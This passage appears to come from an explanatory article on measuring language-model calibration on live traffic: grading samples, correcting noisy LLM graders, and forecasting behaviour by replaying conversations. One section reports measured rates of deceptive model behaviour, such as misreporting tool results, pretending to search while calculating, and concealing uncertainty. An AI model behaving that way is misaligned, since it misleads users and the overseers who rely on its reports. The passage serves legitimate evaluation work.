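Liu, Saeed, Salem, Lamaakal and their colleagues tested the four methods from 2026 on synthetic data, benchmarks and streams that they assembled from existing data sets, not on live traffic. Those data already had labels, so the researchers could count every violation. In deployment, an operator would see only the mistakes that turned up in the checked sample or that users reported.

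## How can calibration be measured on live traffic?

To measure calibration on live traffic, a developer can take a random sample of real requests, record the system's confidence in each answer and have independent graders decide whether the answer is right. The developer then compares confidence with accuracy at each confidence level and for each kind of request.

The system should record its confidence when it answers, before anyone grades the answer. Kim and Kang found that the probability of the same answer depends heavily on the prompt, so a number obtained later may differ from the one the system acted on. Recording it first also prevents anyone from trying several measures of confidence and keeping the one that best fits the grades. Graders shouldn't see the number, because they may check an answer less carefully if the system was 99% sure of it.

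### How many answers to grade

If accuracy is about $a$ and the developer wants a 95% margin of error of $m$, the number of graded answers needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{m^2}.$$

Estimating a confidence bin's accuracy to within five percentage points takes 246 answers if the accuracy is 80%, so ten such bins take about 2,460. A bin with 50% accuracy needs 385 answers and one with 95% needs only 73, though five points is a wide margin when only 5% of answers are wrong. These figures hold only if the answers are independent, so 246 answers from 50 long conversations give a less precise estimate.

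A simple random sample fills the bins unevenly. If only 2% of answers have a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, it takes about 12,300 random answers to get 246 in that bin. Since the system records confidence for every answer, evaluators can instead pick 246 answers at random from each bin, which leaves fewer to grade.

When graders sample confidence bins at different rates, the gap between confidence and accuracy within each bin needs no adjustment, but figures for the traffic as a whole do. Each answer gets a weight equal to its bin's share of traffic divided by its bin's share of the sample. Suppose a system gives 90% of its answers at confidence 0.95 and the rest at 0.60. Graders check 250 answers at each level and find that 92% and 50% are right. Accuracy in the sample is 71%, but with weights of 1.8 and 0.2 it is 87.8%, the correct estimate for the traffic. The weights also lower the estimated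 expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.065 to 0.037.

ECE tends to be too high in small samples because it averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. At 80% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated system would have an average gap of about 0.06 with 25 graded answers per bin and 0.02 with 246, so an ECE of 0.02 from the larger sample is no evidence of miscalibration.

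Measuring calibration separately for each kind of request requires more graded answers. Ten bins for each of five subjects would need about 12,300. Comparing average confidence with overall accuracy in each subject needs only about 246 per subject, and would have revealed the homework helper's overconfidence on calculus. But it would miss overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out within a subject, so two or three wide bins per subject may be a reasonable compromise.

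### When the grader makes mistakes

People can grade a few thousand answers once, but developers who want to repeat the measurement every month often use a language model as the grader. Suppose the grader passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 90% of answers are right, it passes 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 87.5% of them. Here is how a perfectly calibrated system would look:

| Confidence and true accuracy | Accuracy according to the grader |
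|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.875 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 |

The system appears overconfident above 0.8 and underconfident below it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the general rule for where the error changes direction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If the grader passes a share $q_1$ of right answers and fails a share $q_0$ of wrong answers, it overestimates accuracy when the true value is below $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$ and underestimates it when the true value is above. Here that threshold is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8.

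If $p$ is the share of all answers that the grader passes and $\theta$ is the true accuracy, then $p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$. Solving for $\theta$, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In the example, this gives (0.875 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.675/0.75 = 0.90, which is the true accuracy. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to use the results of an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

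The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.75 also enlarges the sampling error. With 246 answers in a bin, the margin of error grows from 4.1 points to 5.5, even if the grader's error rates are known exactly. If those rates are estimated from human checks of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, it grows to 7.6. Most of the added uncertainty comes from $q_1$, since most answers are right. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to decide how to divide the human checks between right and wrong answers. In this example, the best split is about five right answers for each wrong one.

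The grader's overall rate of agreement with people isn't enough to make the correction. Suppose 90% of claims are right. A grader that passes 75% of right claims and 25% of wrong ones agrees with the truth 75% of the time, and so does one that passes 80% of right claims and 70% of wrong ones. But the denominator of the correction is 0.5 for the first grader and 0.1 for the second. A useless grader that passes every claim would agree with the truth 90% of the time.

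The GPT-5 system card reports only that people and the grader agreed on 75% of factual claims. OpenAI staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than people did. But the grader marked at most 12.9% of any of the four models' claims as incorrect, too few to account for disagreement on 25% of claims. Either the checked claims contained more errors than usual, or people also rejected many claims that the grader had passed. If people miss real errors, correcting the grader to match them would make the estimate worse.

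### Grader errors that depend on confidence, subject or model

Using one correction for every bin assumes that the grader's error rates are the same at every confidence level. This can be false if the grader and the system make the same mistakes. Suppose 85% of answers at confidence 0.95 are right, and the grader passes 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. It then passes 89.75% of answers overall. A correction that assumes it passes only 20% of wrong answers gives an estimated accuracy of 93%, so a system that is overconfident by ten points looks almost calibrated.

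*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that grading errors unrelated to confidence also distort measured ranking quality, pulling AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any measure of confidence. With the original grader and 90% accuracy, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as about 0.69.

Grading errors can make one confidence measure look better than another if they share a cause with it. Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low confidence, and some scores based on word overlap are also lower for long answers. In tests with four models and four question sets, Santilli and colleagues found that answer length alone did about as well as real confidence measures when such scores were used for grading, but came last when language models did the grading. Language-model graders also agreed best with human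 labels on 450 answers, but the team warns against using the same model both to grade answers and to measure confidence.

A grader's error rates can also differ between subjects and models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The denominator of the correction was 0.40 and 0.52 respectively on mathematics, but 0.09 and 0.38 on biology. Dividing by 0.09 makes the sampling error about eleven times as large. In a biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the less accurate model appear better with high confidence. A developer who reuses old error rates after upgrading a model could make the same mistake.

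One alternative is prediction-powered inference, in which people grade a random part of the live sample. Suppose the grader passes 87% of 3,000 answers but 85% of the 300 that people also grade, and people pass 88% of those 300. The grader's lower pass rate on the 300 suggests they were slightly harder than the rest, so the simplest version of the method adds the two-point difference to the people's 88% and estimates an accuracy of 90%. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version gave reliable margins of error even with a weak grader. Choosing the human-graded answers at random from the live sample avoids the bias that Lee and colleagues say such methods can have when those answers come from a different distribution.

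### Answers with unknown outcomes

Developers often learn that an answer was wrong only if someone complains. Suppose 60% of a system's answers at confidence 0.6 are right, and 70% of its answers at 0.9 are right. Users report 40% of the mistakes in the first group but only 10% in the second, because people are less likely to question a confident answer. If the developer counts every answer without a complaint as right, accuracy appears to be 84% in the first group and 97% in the second. At 0.9, the system is overconfident by 20 points but appears underconfident by 7.

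Measuring accuracy only on answers that users complained about makes it look too low, as in OpenAI's tests on user-flagged conversations. User acceptance can't replace grading, because users reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones.

A system that withholds low-confidence answers creates another gap in the data. Suppose it produces 10,000 answers a day and withholds the 2,000 with a confidence below 0.7. Grading only the answers users saw can't show whether that threshold is too strict. The developer can also grade a random 5% of the withheld answers without showing them to users. If 75 of those 100 are correct, the system is withholding about 1,500 correct answers a day, give or take 170. When the developer calculates figures for all the answers, each of the 100 should count 20 times, because it represents 20 withheld answers.

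If the model outputs "I don't know", there is no answer to grade. Researchers can prompt it again to guess, but the new instruction may change both the answer and the confidence. The guess is therefore more direct evidence of what the model could have answered than of its calibration in the original conversation.

Graders also won't be able to judge some answers, for example because the answer depends on a document they can't see. Leaving these out biases the accuracy estimate unless they are right as often as the rest. If 10% of the answers in a bin can't be graded and 80% of the others are right, accuracy in that bin could be anywhere from 72% to 82%. This uncertainty is in addition to the sampling error, and it doesn't shrink with more samples.

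### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Live sampling can measure a model only after its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) tested a way to get similar evidence earlier. The team took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. A grader then counted unwanted behaviours, such as hateful content or false reports about tools, and the team used the counts to forecast how often the new model would show those behaviours after release.

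Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. About 700,000 of these came from GPT-5.4's deployment, which let the team check its forecasts for that model. The team registered its first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts in April, after the release. When they made the revisions, nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes they would use to check the forecasts.

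The team compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts, which come from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. In categories of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). These 13 cases come from three releases, and only four concern GPT-5.4. The simulation was right in all four of those, and the difficult prompts were right in two. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

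The forecasts were less reliable about the size of the rates. These are four of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misreporting what tools returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
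| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The last forecast had the largest error and was too low by a factor of 21. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. It was more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

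Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT system, which better engineering might remove. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The sample of conversations also excluded business customers, file attachments and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so even an accurate forecast would cover only part of the traffic.

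Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. If calibration varies as much, a sample from one week could be a poor guide to the next month, and several small samples from different weeks would be more useful than one large one.

### Replay with public conversations

People outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The team replayed 100,000 chats with each of three newer models. The forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate 63.9% of the time, where chance is 50%.

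Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. Forecasts from WildChat had errors about 37 times as large in six categories that they associate with tool use and longer tasks as in the other categories. The six include concealed uncertainty and fabricated facts, the two closest to calibration. Forecasts of concealed uncertainty also became about three times worse when the grader couldn't read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders normally can't see. WildChat's age and its short chats may both contribute. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

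### What it would take to forecast calibration

Deployment simulation has forecast how often models misbehave, which is different from how well their confidence matches their accuracy. A model that conceals its uncertainty less often may still be overconfident when it states its confidence as a number. To forecast calibration, developers would have to record the new model's confidence in every replayed answer, grade the answers for correctness and publish the expected accuracy at each confidence level before release. After release, they would grade a random sample of live answers in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

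The forecast would need to be fairly precise. Suppose the forecast is that 5% of answers at confidence 0.95 will be wrong. If that is too low by a factor of 1.75, the average error with private conversations, the true figure is 8.75%, and a model forecast to be calibrated is overconfident by 3.75 points. Wrong answers are much more common than most of the behaviours in the study, which would at least reduce the sampling error. The forecast should also be more accurate than simply assuming that accuracy at each confidence level will stay the same as for the previous model, since the equivalent assumption was hard to improve on for misbehaviour.

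Replaying answers that depend on web searches or other tools is harder, because the tools may no longer return the same results. For coding tasks inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools. When the model had access to the original code, past tool results and other aids, its simulated runs passed for real ones 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. Even a realistic simulation could distort a calibration measurement, because a plausible but false search result could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

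OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses simulation to forecast 10% less concealed uncertainty for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations, rates in this group of behaviours were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations may cancel some of that error, but a 10% change is still small by comparison. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation.

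Even without a forecast, developers could grade replayed conversations for correctness and use them as recalibration data that resembles users' questions more closely than a benchmark does.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Grading live answers takes the most work, but accuracy can be estimated without it, from confidence scores alone. Average thresholded confidence, a method from Garg and colleagues, estimates the live error rate as the share of live answers whose confidence falls below a threshold chosen on the benchmark. This works if that share rises and falls with the real error rate, as it might when blurrier pictures lower both a classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

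Suppose 20% of benchmark answers are wrong and 20% have a confidence below 0.7, so the method sets its threshold at 0.7. In live traffic, 25% of answers fall below the threshold, so the method estimates an accuracy of 75%. If average confidence is 0.80, the system appears overconfident by five points. But if users also ask about unfamiliar subjects on which the system is confidently wrong, its accuracy could be 60% and its overconfidence 20 points. The method relies on the same scores whose calibration is in question, so it can fail when those scores become unreliable. It also gives only one overall figure, which can't show overconfidence at some confidence levels that is offset by underconfidence at others.

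Another approach is to compare two models' answers. If the models are equally accurate, make independent mistakes and never give the same wrong answer, the share of questions they agree on is the square of their accuracy. If they agreed on 81% of questions, each would be right 90% of the time.

Models trained on similar text often share mistakes. For example, two chatbots that both learned the shop's old return period would agree on "60 days" every time. Suppose two models are both right on 76% of questions, each is right alone on 8%, and both are wrong on the remaining 8%, including 5% of all questions where they give the same wrong answer. They still agree on 81% of questions, but each is right on only 84%.

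Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, because at least one model must be wrong when they give different answers to a question with only one right answer. If two models disagree on 19% of such questions, their average error rate must be at least 9.5%, whether or not their mistakes are independent. That can be enough to show that a system is overconfident, but agreement can't show that it is calibrated, because the models might share any number of mistakes.

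Estimates made without labels can still help a developer decide what to grade first, such as a subject where two models have started to disagree more often. Prediction-powered inference can also use these estimates in place of grades, and correct their errors with a random sample of graded answers. With plenty of unlabelled traffic, an estimate that correlates at 0.5 with the grades would cut the number of graded answers needed to measure overall accuracy by about a quarter.
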